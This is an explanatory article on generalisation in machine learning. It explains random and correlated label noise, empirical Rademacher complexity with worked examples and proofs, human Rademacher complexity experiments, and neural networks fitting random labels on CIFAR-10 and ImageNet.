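# Training on random and correlated labels: generalisation error and empirical Rademacher complexity

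## Random labels, correlated labels and the generalisation gap

Generalisation is a trained model's performance on examples that were not in its training data. A model can do well on its training examples because it has learned a pattern that also holds for new examples, or because it has memorised the answers. One way to distinguish these cases is to train on random labels. Researchers take a set of photographs, replace the correct labels ("cat", "truck") with randomly chosen ones, and train as usual. Since no pattern now links picture to label, any success on the training data comes from the model's ability to fit noise. Empirical Rademacher complexity, a quantity from statistical learning theory, measures this ability for a whole family of models and gives an upper bound on how much the error on new data can exceed the error on the training data. The standard theory and experiments use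 random labels that are independent of one another. In collected data, labels often depend on one another and wrong labels often follow a pattern, so results for independent noise do not automatically apply.

### The sample, the errors and the gap

A training sample S is a list of n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an input and each y its label. The usual example in this literature is CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour images, 50,000 of them for training. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels and belongs to one of ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats or trucks. The theory assumes that every pair, whether in the sample or new, is drawn independently from the same unknown probability distribution D. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, but say that the puzzles about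 random labels do not depend on it.

A learning method chooses a function from inputs to labels, and it chooses from a limited stock. That stock is the hypothesis class, written H. For a neural network, H holds one function for each possible setting of the connection weights, and training is the search for a good setting. A loss then scores a single prediction. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. (Networks mostly train on a smoother loss, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label.) With the zero-one loss, the definitions are:

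training error of h = (number of i with h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ) / n

test error of h = probability that h(x) ≠ y for a new pair (x, y) from D

generalisation gap of h = test error − training error

Nobody knows D, so researchers estimate the test error on examples kept out of training. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, write the test error as the training error plus the gap. When the training error is close to zero, the test error is therefore almost equal to the gap.

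"Generalisation error" has several meanings in this literature. In the well-known random-label paper by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), it means the gap between training and test error. *The Method of Gaps* (2024) uses it for the expected value of that gap. Two widely used textbooks, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014) and *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), use it for the test error itself. Hardt and Recht list "excess risk" as another synonym for the gap, whereas *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) reserves that term for the difference between a function's test error and the lowest test error in its class. The confusion does little harm when the training error is zero, because the gap and the test error are then equal, but it matters when a model leaves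 some of its training labels unfitted.

A function fixed before the sample is drawn has hardly any generalisation gap. Its training error is an average over n independent trials, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far such an average strays from its expected value. The gap exceeds √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) with probability at most δ, which is about 0.55 percentage points for n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05. Learning methods break the condition because they use the sample to choose the function. The chosen function's training error therefore tends to be too low, and a richer class allows a larger bias.

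### A lookup table for random labels

The extreme case can occur without a neural network. Suppose each of the 50,000 training images is given a label at random from the ten classes, and the model is a lookup table that returns the stored label for any image in the table and "aeroplane" for any other image. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use a two-label version of this predictor as their first example of overfitting. The training error is 0% if no image occurs twice with conflicting labels. For a new image, the table returns "aeroplane", which matches a random label one time in ten, so the expected test error is 90% and the gap is 90 percentage points.

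This can't be inferred from the 0% training error. Because the table only stores answers, it would have the same two error rates with correct labels, as long as the test images are new and a tenth of them show aeroplanes. Random labels became interesting because Zhang and colleagues found, in experiments on CIFAR-10, that networks that generalise from correct labels resemble the table when trained on random ones, with training accuracy at or near 100% and test accuracy of about 10%. Unlike the table, a trained network has no fixed fallback answer. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, found that networks fitted to the same random labels from different starting weights made confident but conflicting predictions on unseen images, with accuracy still near chance.

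Test results after training on random labels must also state whether the test labels are fresh random ones or the correct ones. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) reports networks that reach zero training error and fail on both. They were mathematically certain to fail on fresh random labels, but their failure on the correct labels is a finding about learners that start without knowledge of the classes. A method with a good cat detector built in could store the random training labels as exceptions and still label new cats correctly.

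### Why no learner can beat chance

Suppose that the new label Y is equally likely to be any of k classes and is independent of both the new input X and the training sample S. The prediction is some function of S and X, perhaps with a few coin flips of the learner's own. Y is therefore independent of the prediction too, and whatever class the prediction names, Y falls in that class with probability 1/k. Summing over the classes c:

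P(prediction = Y) = Σ P(prediction = c) · P(Y = c) = (1/k) · Σ P(prediction = c) = 1/k

This calculation does not depend on the size of H, the amount of data or the length of training. With ten equally likely classes, every method gets exactly 10% accuracy on average. If some classes are more likely than others, "chance" has to mean the accuracy of the best constant guess. For example, if the label is "cat" 70% of the time regardless of the picture, a learner can learn from the sample to always answer "cat", and the most it can achieve on average is 70%.

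The argument relies on labels being independent both of their inputs and of each other. Ordinary learning is possible because labels depend on their inputs. The effect of dependence between labels is easier to see in a toy problem from *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021). A bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, reeking or not, which makes eight possible bowls. Each is tasty or not, which makes 256 possible labellings. A learner sees six bowls with their labels and has to guess the labels of the other two. Four labellings fit what it has seen, and any pair of guesses is entirely right under one of them, half right under two and entirely wrong under one. If all labellings are equally likely, every learner has an expected error of one half on the unseen bowls.

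This is a small instance of the no-free-lunch theorems, which Wolpert and Schaffer published in the 1990s. Some readers have taken these theorems to prove that all learning algorithms are equally good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject that reading because the result depends on giving every labelling the same weight, and they see no justification for doing so. Giving all 256 labellings the same weight is the same as flipping a separate fair coin for each bowl. As von Luxburg and Schölkopf observe in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), the training labels are then independent of all the others, so knowing them does not help to predict the rest.

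If a single coin flip instead decides all eight labels, either every bowl is tasty or none is. Each label is still fifty-fifty and unrelated to temperature, colour or smell, but knowing one label determines the other seven. Dependence between labels can help less than this. If the only rule is that the number of tasty bowls is even, then after six labels are known, each of the remaining two is still fifty-fifty, and the eighth is determined only once the seventh is known.

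### Four kinds of random or wrong labels

The phrase "noisy labels" covers situations that behave very differently. A set of 1,000 photographs, 500 of cats and 500 of dogs, is enough to distinguish four of these situations.

To create independent random labels, an experimenter flips a fair coin for each photograph to choose "cat" or "dog", then keeps the labels fixed throughout training. About half the labels will be correct by chance, and the experimenter should leave them unchanged. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) explains that if only wrong labels are allowed, each label rules out a class and so carries information about the picture. With two classes, a label that is always wrong identifies the correct class.

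Randomly flipping a fraction of the labels in a clean set is a milder case. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 photographs are chosen at random and their labels swapped, so that 80% of the labels still match the pictures. A model that interpolates fits every training label exactly, including the 200 wrong ones. If new labels also have a one-in-five chance of being swapped, even a perfect classifier of cats and dogs has a test error of 20%. An interpolating model therefore has a gap of at least 20 points however large the sample, and Sterkenburg and colleagues derive the same floor for any noise level. The floor no longer applies if the test labels are clean. A model with error e on clean labels has error 0.2 + 0.6e on labels with these flips, so an error of 5% on clean labels becomes 23% on flipped ones. The perfect classifier has 20% training error and 0% error on clean test labels, which gives it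 a gap of minus 20 points.

Papers also count flipped labels differently. Zhang and colleagues replace each label, with probability p, by a random class that may be the correct one, so p = 0.2 with ten classes makes about 18% of the labels wrong. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a similar mixture, but its random labels represent facts worth memorising, and it scores a model both on recalling them and on learning the rule behind the remaining labels.

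Labels are correlated with one another if, for example, the 1,000 photographs show 100 animals, ten photographs of each, and one coin flip per animal sets the label on all ten. Each label is still a fair coin toss, independent of species. But the set now contains only 100 coin flips, so a model that can recognise individual animals has far less to memorise. Such a model also beats chance on a new photograph of an animal from the training set, because the same coin flip sets its label, while its accuracy stays at 50% on animals it was not trained on. The test error therefore depends on which animals are in the test set, which is not the case when each label has its own coin flip.

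When label errors are systematic, the photograph still determines the label completely. Suppose the annotator labels every small dog as a cat, and 100 of the 500 dogs are small. A tenth of all the labels are then wrong, but a model can learn the annotator's rule like any other. It can reach 0% error both in training and on new photographs labelled by the same annotator, so the generalisation gap is zero. Against correct labels, the model is wrong on a tenth of the photographs, assuming the same share of small dogs. Comparing training error with test error cannot reveal this, because both sets of labels contain the same mistake.

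The last two examples are easy to confuse because in both, one label helps to predict another. Once the photographs are known, however, the mistaken annotator's labels are fixed, while the labels from one coin per animal are still random and correlated. Real data can contain both kinds of dependence.

### Fitting noise as a way to measure a class

Independent random labels are useful for measuring overfitting because there is nothing to learn from them. With two equally likely classes, every learner's test error is known in advance to be 50%. If the training error is below 50%, the gap is entirely due to overfitting, and its size depends only on the hypothesis class and the inputs.

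If the labels on the 1,000 photographs are set by coin flips, a class with a single function matches 500 of them on average. A class with two functions, "always cat" and "always dog", matches about 513 on average, because the flips rarely split evenly and one can choose the better function after seeing the labels. The class of all lookup tables matches all 1,000. The match rate also depends on sample size. The two-function class would match 69% of the labels on average for four photographs, compared with 51% for a thousand.

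A class's ability to fit random labels matters for real labels because a real sample also contains accidents, regularities in these particular 1,000 photographs that other photographs lack. A class that can hardly match coin flips can hardly match such accidents either, so if one of its functions fits the real labels well, the fit probably reflects a pattern that continues outside the sample. Blum (2022), in the lecture slides *Rademacher Bounds*, states that a class overfits the true labels by at most twice the amount by which it overfits random ones, plus a small term. Before the small term is added, this bound is about 2.5 percentage points for the two-function class and 100 points for the lookup tables. A bound of 100 points guarantees nothing, but, as Sterkenburg and colleagues stress, a model can generalise well without such a guarantee.

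## Empirical Rademacher complexity and the bound it gives

If the two labels are +1 and −1 instead of "cat" and "dog", a short formula expresses how well a class can match coin flips. Take a sample S with inputs x₁, …, xₙ, and let σ₁, …, σₙ be random signs, that is, independent values of +1 or −1 with probability one half each. For a function h with outputs +1 and −1, the product σᵢh(xᵢ) is 1 if h agrees with the sign and −1 if it does not. The empirical Rademacher complexity of the class H on the sample S is

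R̂(H) = E_σ [ sup over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) ]

Here E_σ is the average over all 2ⁿ possible assignments of the signs. For each assignment, the supremum, "sup", is the highest correlation with the signs that any function in the class achieves, or the limit that the correlations approach if none achieves it. The complexity is "empirical" because the inputs stay fixed, and it does not depend on the true labels. Averaging R̂(H) over samples gives the expected Rademacher complexity.

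The correlation in the formula is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements, so a function that gets 45% of the signs wrong has a correlation of 10%. Schapire and Shi (2013), in *Theoretical Machine Learning*, derive the general relation: the correlation of h with the signs equals 1 minus twice its training error on them. The function with the highest correlation is therefore the one with the lowest error, and

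R̂(H) = 1 − 2 × (average lowest training error on random signs)

For classes with outputs of ±1, the empirical Rademacher complexity lies between 0 and 1. The identity also explains the factor of two in the rule that a class overfits true labels by at most twice as much as random ones. If the best function has an average error of ½ − α on random signs, the class overfits noise by α, and its complexity is 2α.

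Some published values use a different scale. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, which most later work cites for the bound, multiply the sum by 2/n and take its absolute value before the supremum, so their complexity runs from 0 to 2. The University of Washington lecture slides *Generalization Theory for Deep Learning* omit the division by n. Sutherland (2023) notes in *Rademacher Complexity* that many sources keep the absolute value, but the definition without it is now more common. The absolute value makes no difference when H contains the negative of each of its functions. It does matter for a class with one function, whose complexity on four points is 0 without the absolute value and 0.375 with it.

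### Small classes worked by hand

A class with a single function matches half the signs on average, so its complexity is 0.

Now take the two constant functions, "always +1" and "always −1", on four points. In 2 of the 16 possible draws of signs, all four signs are equal and one of the constants makes no errors. In 8 draws the signs split three to one, and the better constant makes one error. In the remaining 6 they split evenly, and both constants make two errors. The lowest number of errors averages (2·0 + 8·1 + 6·2)/16 = 1.25 out of four, an error rate of 0.3125, so the complexity is 1 − 2·0.3125 = 0.375.

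A one-sided threshold function outputs −1 below some cut-off and +1 at or above it. On three points in ascending order, these functions can produce the labellings −−−, −−+, −++ and +++. The best threshold makes no error when the random signs match one of these four labellings, and exactly one error for each of the other four draws (++−, +−+, +−− and −+−). The average lowest error is therefore ½ · ⅓ = 1/6, and the complexity is 2/3.

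A class that realises every labelling of the sample can always match the random signs, so its complexity is 1. Sutherland adds the condition that the sample has no duplicates. If the sample is two copies of one photograph, the two signs differ half the time and no function can then match both, so even the class of all functions has a complexity of ½. The complexity therefore depends on both the class and the inputs.

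### Massart's lemma

Going through every draw of the signs is hopeless for a realistic sample, but an upper bound needs only the number of different labellings that the class produces on it. Abernethy and Chang (2015), in *Rademacher Complexity and Massart's Lemma*, give the standard result with its proof. Let A be a finite set of vectors in n dimensions, none longer than r. Massart's lemma states that

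E_σ [ max over a in A of Σ σᵢaᵢ ] ≤ r·√(2 ln|A|)

The proof bounds the exponential of t times the left-hand side, for a number t > 0. Moving the exponential inside the average can only increase it (Jensen's inequality), and so can replacing the maximum over A by a sum over A. Because the signs are independent, the average for each vector factors into n averages, one per coordinate, each at most exp(t²aᵢ²/2). The whole expression is therefore at most |A|·exp(t²r²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the left-hand side is at most ln|A|/t + tr²/2. This is smallest at t = √(2 ln|A|)/r, where it equals the stated bound.

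A labelling of n points is a vector of n entries ±1, with Euclidean length √n. If H produces N different labellings of the sample, applying the lemma and dividing by n gives R̂(H) ≤ √(2 ln N / n). Thresholds on 10,000 distinct points produce 10,001 labellings, one for each possible position of the cut-off, so the bound is about 0.043.

For thresholds, we can also calculate the complexity directly to see how loose the lemma's bound is. A cut-off after the k-th point has a score equal to the sum of all the signs minus twice the sum of the first k. The sum of all the signs averages zero, so the complexity is 2/n times the average highest point of a random walk that starts at zero and takes n fair steps. For three points, the average highest point is exactly 1, which gives the 2/3 found above. For n = 10,000, it is about 79, and the complexity is about 0.016. The lemma is loose here because neighbouring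 cut-offs produce almost the same labelling, but its proof adds up the contributions of all 10,001 cut-offs without accounting for this overlap.

| Class | Points | Labellings | Average lowest error | Complexity | Massart's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One function | any n | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Two constants | 4 | 2 | 0.313 | 0.375 | 0.589 |
| Thresholds | 3 | 4 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.961 |
| Thresholds | 10,000 | 10,001 | 0.492 | 0.016 | 0.043 |
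| Every labelling | n distinct | 2ⁿ | 0 | 1 | 1.177 |

Counting labellings also connects Rademacher complexity to the older Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points on which a class realises every labelling. Bounds based on the VC dimension hold for every input distribution, so they must allow for the worst one. For this reason, Koltchinskii proposed a penalty based on random signs as a replacement in *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization*. One can compute this penalty from the data at hand, and the VC penalties are conservative upper bounds on it.

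### Classes limited by a norm

Counting does not help with linear functions that have real-valued outputs, since there are infinitely many of them even on a single point. What keeps their complexity down is a limit on the size of the weights. Let φ(x) be the vector of features that a method computes from the input x, and let H contain all functions h(x) = ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ with weight vector w no longer than B. This is a norm ball of radius B. The kernel matrix K holds the similarities Kᵢⱼ = ⟨φ(xᵢ), φ(xⱼ)⟩ between training inputs, and its trace, tr K, is the sum of the diagonal entries, which are the squared lengths of the feature vectors. Then

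R̂(H) = (1/n) E sup over w of ⟨w, Σ σᵢφ(xᵢ)⟩

= (B/n) E ‖Σ σᵢφ(xᵢ)‖

≤ (B/n) √( E ‖Σ σᵢφ(xᵢ)‖² )

= (B/n) √( Σᵢⱼ E[σᵢσⱼ] Kᵢⱼ ) = B·√(tr K) / n

The second line holds because the best w points in the same direction as the signed sum and has the maximum length B. The inequality is Jensen's again, which says here that an average is never larger than the root of the average square. In the last line, E[σᵢσⱼ] is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, since the signs are independent, so only the diagonal entries of K remain in the sum. If the signs were correlated, the off-diagonal entries would remain too. Bartlett and Mendelson prove this bound with an extra factor of 2, which comes from their definition of Rademacher complexity.

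If every feature vector has length 1, the trace is n and the bound becomes B/√n, which is 0.1 for B = 10 and n = 10,000 examples. This bound does not depend on the number of features. Sutherland compares the resulting guarantee for logistic regression with one derived from covering numbers, which count how many functions are needed to approximate the whole class. The covering-number guarantee has an additional term that grows with the dimension.

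Bartlett and Mendelson also give rules for the complexity of classes built from simpler ones. Multiplying every function in a class by c multiplies its complexity by |c|, and the complexity of a sum of classes is at most the sum of their complexities. Adding all weighted averages of the functions in a class leaves its complexity unchanged, because a weighted average cannot correlate with the random signs better than the best of the functions it averages. For example, the class of weighted averages of a thousand thresholds has the same complexity as the class of single thresholds, even though its functions can be far more complicated.

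### Proof of the bound

An argument called symmetrisation explains why a quantity that ignores the true labels should limit the error on them. According to Koltchinskii, it entered the theory of empirical processes in the early 1980s, well before anyone used it to measure the complexity of a learning method. For a given sample S, let G(S) be the supremum of the generalisation gap over all functions in H. A bound on G(S) applies to whichever function the learning method returns, even though that function depends on S.

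Nobody can compute the test error, so the proof replaces it with the error on an imaginary second sample S′ of n examples from the same distribution D, the ghost sample. The error of h on S′, averaged over ghost samples, is its test error. Therefore

E_S G(S) = E_S sup over h of E_S′ [ err_S′(h) − err_S(h) ] ≤ E_S,S′ sup over h of [ err_S′(h) − err_S(h) ]

On the right-hand side, we choose h after seeing the ghost sample, and extra information cannot make the best choice worse. This step requires each ghost example to have the same distribution as a test example, but the examples within a sample need not be independent.

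Independence enters with the random signs. Pair the i-th training example with the i-th ghost example, and flip a coin for each pair to decide whether the two change places. Write eᵢ(h) for the zero-one loss of h on the i-th training example and eᵢ′(h) for its loss on the ghost partner. A swap reverses the sign of that pair's contribution, so

E_S,S′ sup over h of [ err_S′(h) − err_S(h) ] = E_S,S′,σ sup over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ [ eᵢ′(h) − eᵢ(h) ]

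The equality holds only if swapping some pairs leaves every outcome as likely as before, which requires independent examples. Suppose instead that every sample consists of 100 pictures of a single dog. The sample then shows one dog and the ghost sample another, but swapping half the pairs puts both dogs in each set, which could never happen without the swap. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025), which gives a computer-checked version of the proof, singles out symmetrisation as a step where examples must be independent and identically distributed.

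Next, let the ghost terms and the training terms each choose their own best function, which can only raise the total. Since −σ has the same distribution as σ, and S′ the same as S, the two parts have equal averages:

E_S G(S) ≤ 2 E_S,σ sup over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢeᵢ(h)

This splitting adds no new assumption about the examples. The right-hand side still contains the errors of h, however, and with them the true labels. To pass from the loss to the class itself, note that eᵢ(h) = (1 − yᵢh(xᵢ))/2 when labels are ±1. Substituting this gives

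2 · (1/n) Σ σᵢeᵢ(h) = (1/n) Σ σᵢ − (1/n) Σ σᵢyᵢh(xᵢ)

The term (1/n) Σ σᵢ is the same for every h and averages to zero. In the other term, each −σᵢyᵢ is a random sign multiplied by a fixed ±1, so it is also a random sign, and these signs are still independent. The labels therefore drop out and leave the complexity of H, which gives E_S G(S) ≤ E_S R̂(H). Abernethy and Chang state as a lemma that the complexity of the zero-one losses is half that of H. The lemma holds on any fixed sample, whether or not the examples are independent, but it relies on the signs being independent. If the signs were correlated, multiplying them by the labels would change which of them tend to agree.

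The inequality so far concerns averages over samples, but a researcher has only one sample. McDiarmid's inequality relates the two. If a quantity depends on n independent variables, and changing the i-th variable alone changes it by at most cᵢ, then the probability that it exceeds its average by ε or more is at most exp(−2ε²/Σcᵢ²). Replacing one example changes G(S) by at most 1/n, so with probability at least 1 − δ/2, G(S) is at most its average plus √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). Replacing one example changes R̂(H) by at most 2/n, so with probability at least 1 − δ/2, the average complexity is at most R̂(H) + 2√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

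Both uses of McDiarmid's inequality need independent examples, although, as Sonoda and colleagues point out, the examples may have different distributions. If a sample consists of ten photographs of each of 100 animals, drawing a different animal replaces ten examples at once, and the fluctuations can be correspondingly larger. Adding up the pieces gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every h in H satisfies

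test error ≤ training error + R̂(H) + 3·√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

The guarantee holds for all functions in the class at once, a property called uniform convergence. Bartlett and Mendelson's own version uses the expected complexity instead of the empirical one. Its last term, √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), is smaller, but the expected complexity depends on the unknown distribution D.

The computer-checked proof, written in Lean 4, covers a closely related statement about the absolute difference between average loss in training and on new data. It took Sonoda and colleagues more than two years. One difficulty, which textbooks usually ignore, was that the supremum over an uncountable class may not have a well-defined probability. They first prove the theorem for countable classes, then extend it to classes in which the functions vary continuously with their parameters, so that a countable selection of functions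 comes arbitrarily close to all the others.

### The bound in numbers

For thresholds with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, Massart's lemma bounds the complexity by 0.043, and the confidence term 3·√(ln 40/20,000) is 0.041. So with 95% probability, no threshold has a test error more than 8.4 percentage points above its training error, and one that misclassifies 5% of the training examples will misclassify at most 13.4% of new ones. Using the exact complexity of 0.016 lowers the margin to 5.7 points. Blum compares this bound with an older one, which counts the labellings of a double sample and gives 10.4 points for the same case.

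When data are scarce, the confidence term alone can make the bound vacuous, meaning that it is 1 or more and excludes nothing. At δ = 0.05, the term exceeds 1 for any sample of fewer than 17 examples, whatever the class. A class that fits every labelling has a complexity of 1, so its bound is vacuous however large the sample. Zhang and colleagues expect complexities near 1 for the large networks in their experiments.

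The step from the loss to the class relied on outputs of ±1, so real-valued functions need another argument. For any loss between 0 and 1, the bound contains twice the complexity of the losses. By a lemma of Talagrand's, which Sutherland proves, if the loss changes by at most ρ for each unit of change in the output, its complexity is at most ρ times that of H. Bartlett and Mendelson use a loss that is 1 when the prediction is wrong or exactly on the boundary, falls linearly as a correct output grows in size, and reaches 0 when that size is γ, so ρ = 1/γ. For the norm ball with B = 10, 10,000 inputs of length 1 and γ = 1, the test error is at most the average training loss plus 2 · 0.1 + 0.041, or about 24 percentage points. The bound uses this average loss rather than the fraction of training errors because a barely correct prediction still incurs almost the full loss.

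### A one-sided guarantee

A small complexity guarantees a small gap, but the gap can also be small when the complexity is large. Blum gives an example in which the true label is negative for every input and H contains all functions on a very large domain. The function "negative on the training inputs, positive everywhere else" has a training error of 0 and a test error of almost 1. The function "always negative" has training and test errors of 0. Both functions belong to the same class, so they receive the same bound, which is accurate for the first but uninformative for the second.

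Koltchinskii also gives a lower bound: the largest absolute gap in the class is on average at least E[R̂(H)]/4 − 1/(2√n). If a class has complexity 1 with 10,000 training examples, at least one of its functions will typically have a gap of about 25 points or more. The inequality does not show whether a learning method ever selects such a function, which depends on the method and the labels.

### Estimating the complexity by training

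The identity suggests measuring complexity directly by replacing the labels with coin flips, training, and computing 1 minus twice the training error. Few repetitions are needed. Bartlett and Mendelson prove that the best fit to a single draw of signs is close to the expected complexity, and for 10,000 examples the two differ by less than 0.028 with 95% probability. However, finding the function with the lowest error is a hard optimisation problem for most interesting classes, and Koltchinskii notes that often one has only an approximate solution of unknown accuracy.

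Lozano, in *Model selection using Rademacher Penalization*, avoided the problem by using functions on the interval from 0 to 1 that switch between the two labels at most d times, a class for which a fast algorithm finds the exact minimum. The task was to choose d when the true function switched 99 times and random flips had corrupted 20% of the training labels. Lozano computed a quantity closely related to R̂(H) by flipping each label with probability one half, fitting both the flipped labels and their opposites, and keeping the larger of the two correlations. Adding this penalty to the training error led to better choices of d than a VC-based penalty for samples of 50 to about 1,300 points, and to nearly the same test error for larger samples. The method did about as well as cross-validation, which holds out part of the data for testing, on samples of up to 900 points, and better on larger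 ones. These results are averages over ten trials on one artificial problem.

For a neural network, nobody knows the exact lowest error that the class can reach on random signs. The function the optimiser finds has at least that error, so 1 minus twice its error is, on average, at most the true complexity. An upper bound computed from an underestimate of the complexity is no longer guaranteed to hold. A training error near zero on random signs shows that the complexity is close to 1, but a high training error may mean either that the class is limited or that training stopped before reaching the minimum.

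*Generalization by Recognizing Confusion* (2020) illustrates the ambiguity. It examines self-adaptive training, which gradually replaces the given labels with the model's own predictions. Networks trained this way failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10, and the paper takes this as evidence that the method's complexity is low and might yield a proof of generalisation. But the same architecture can fit random labels under ordinary training, so the class of all functions it can represent is as rich as before. One could define a smaller class of only the functions that self-adaptive training can produce, but it would have to include the functions produced from every possible training set. The experiment does not rule out that one of these functions matches the random signs, even though training on those signs as labels did not produce it.

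*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) uses random labels to study memorization during normal training. Each training image has a fixed random label in addition to its correct one, and a second output layer learns to predict the random label from the network's internal features. The features are trained only on the correct labels. In an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the extra layer predicted about 70% of the random labels by the end of training. It failed when the features came from a network with untrained weights, so the ability had developed during training. Three standard methods for limiting overfitting (dropout, weight decay and label smoothing) all reduced this ability.

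Becker and colleagues treat this accuracy as a proxy for Rademacher complexity. It is only a proxy because it measures what one layer can extract from features used for a different task, whereas the supremum ranges over every function the whole network could compute. They also trained the features to make the random labels unpredictable, which reduced the extra layer's accuracy to chance. Test accuracy then rose by 1.5 percentage points to 68.5% on ImageNet, but fell with a different network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. A lower complexity would tighten the bound in both cases, but test error can still rise when the upper bound on the gap is tighter.

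### How well people fit random labels

The formula uses only inputs, random signs and a learner's answers, so the learner can be a person. *Human Rademacher Complexity* (Zhu, Rogers and Gibson, 2009) measured how well 80 undergraduates could learn random labels. Half of the students saw computer-generated shapes that ranged from spiky to smooth, and the other half saw English words with strongly positive or negative associations. Each student had three minutes to study a sheet of 5, 10, 20 or 40 items, each marked A or B at random. The students then did ten arithmetic problems to clear short-term memory, and sorted the same items in a new order and without labels. The experimenters did not tell them that the labels were random or that the items were the same.

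Zhu and colleagues estimated the complexity as the average correlation between a student's answers and the random labels, over the ten students in each group. They use Bartlett and Mendelson's scale, so the values here are halved. The value for five words is 0.88, and their bounds imply about 0.80 for five shapes. For forty items, the values fall to about 0.33 for words and 0.14 for shapes. Complexity was significantly higher for words than for shapes at every sample size except the smallest.

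In interviews, the students described how they had fitted the noise. With five items, nine out of ten in each group offered a rule, such as whether the word contains the letter T. One student had to learn that "queen", "meadow" and "grenade" were B and that "conflict" and "skull" were A. The student made up a story in which a grenade lands in a queen's meadow, with B for what came before the conflict and A for what came after. With forty items, about half the students said they thought the labels were random.

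Zhu and colleagues then tested the bound on 40 other students, who learned real categories from 5 or 40 examples and also classified 100 new items. Two tasks used shapes (spiky against smooth, and middling against extreme) and two used words (positive against negative, and short against long). The complexity does not depend on the true labels, so both tasks with the same material share one value for each sample size. With 5 examples, the 95% bound on the test error was at least 1.35 for shapes and 1.43 for words, so it was vacuous for all 20 students. With 40 examples, it was below 1 for 18 of the other 20. The bounds were tightest on the spiky-against-smooth task, where they were between 0.34 and 0.39 and observed test errors were between 0.01 and 0.14.

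No student's test error exceeded the bound, although at the 95% level two of the 40 might have. This is weaker confirmation because 22 of the 40 bounds were above 1, which test error cannot exceed. The average gap also grew with the measured complexity, which is more informative. In the short-against-long task with five words, where complexity was highest, all five students classified their training words perfectly. One of them had concluded that the category was things one can go inside. The students' error rates on new words ranged from 26% to 69%.

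The measured values can be too low or too high. Zhu and colleagues have to assume that students use the best rule they can, so a student who forgets a label or loses interest lowers the estimate, just as a poor optimiser does for a network. The absolute value in their definition raises the estimate, because a student who gets most labels wrong counts as having fitted them in reverse. Guessing would produce an average of 0.375 on five items and 0.125 on forty. The 0.14 measured for forty shapes is therefore hardly distinguishable from guessing, while the 0.33 for forty words is well above it.

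## What happens when neural networks are trained on random labels

In 2016, Zhang and colleagues showed that several neural networks that classify photographs well can also fit random labels on tens of thousands of images. They replaced only the labels, keeping the architecture, the training algorithm and its settings the same. The algorithm was stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small batch of training examples and shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss on that batch. Each image kept the same random label in every epoch, or full pass through the training set.

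The experiments used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. A multilayer perceptron connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next, and its design doesn't account for how an image is laid out. The CIFAR-10 networks had between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights. The table gives accuracies in per cent for networks trained without any of the usual measures against overfitting.

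| Data and network | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small Inception | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| CIFAR-10, small AlexNet | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| CIFAR-10, perceptron with three hidden layers | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| CIFAR-10, perceptron with one hidden layer | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |
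| ImageNet, Inception V3 | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

After training on random labels, test accuracy was at chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. The ImageNet network failed to fit about 58,000 of its random labels. Zhang and colleagues had not adjusted any settings for the random labels and thought some tuning would probably bring the training accuracy to 100%. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeats the experiment at a constant learning rate and reports that an LSTM, a type of network built for sequences, did not fit all its random labels.

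Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n distinct inputs of d numbers each. For their cropped CIFAR-10 images, that is about 102,000 weights, less than a tenth of the number in their smallest network. It is no surprise, then, that weights fitting the random labels exist, but it was surprising that ordinary training finds them. When they republished the paper in 2021 as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, they described the experiment as a test of effective capacity, the range of functions that a training procedure can reach in practice, as opposed to all those the network could represent.

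### Scrambled images and partly random labels

Zhang and colleagues also destroyed the structure of the images. In one version, they applied the same random rearrangement of pixels to every image. In another, they used a different one for each image, and in a third they replaced the images with random noise of the same mean and variance. The small Inception network fitted the training set perfectly each time.

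With random labels on intact photographs, the training loss hardly fell at first, then dropped quickly. It began to fall sooner when the images were noise. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images are easier to give different labels because they differ more from one another than two photographs of cats do. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, observed the same slow start, which they call the hunting stage, in several other networks, but not with true labels. They attribute this to similar images with different labels pushing the weights in opposite directions, which partly cancels the updates until the network has developed features that separate the images. They did not test this directly.

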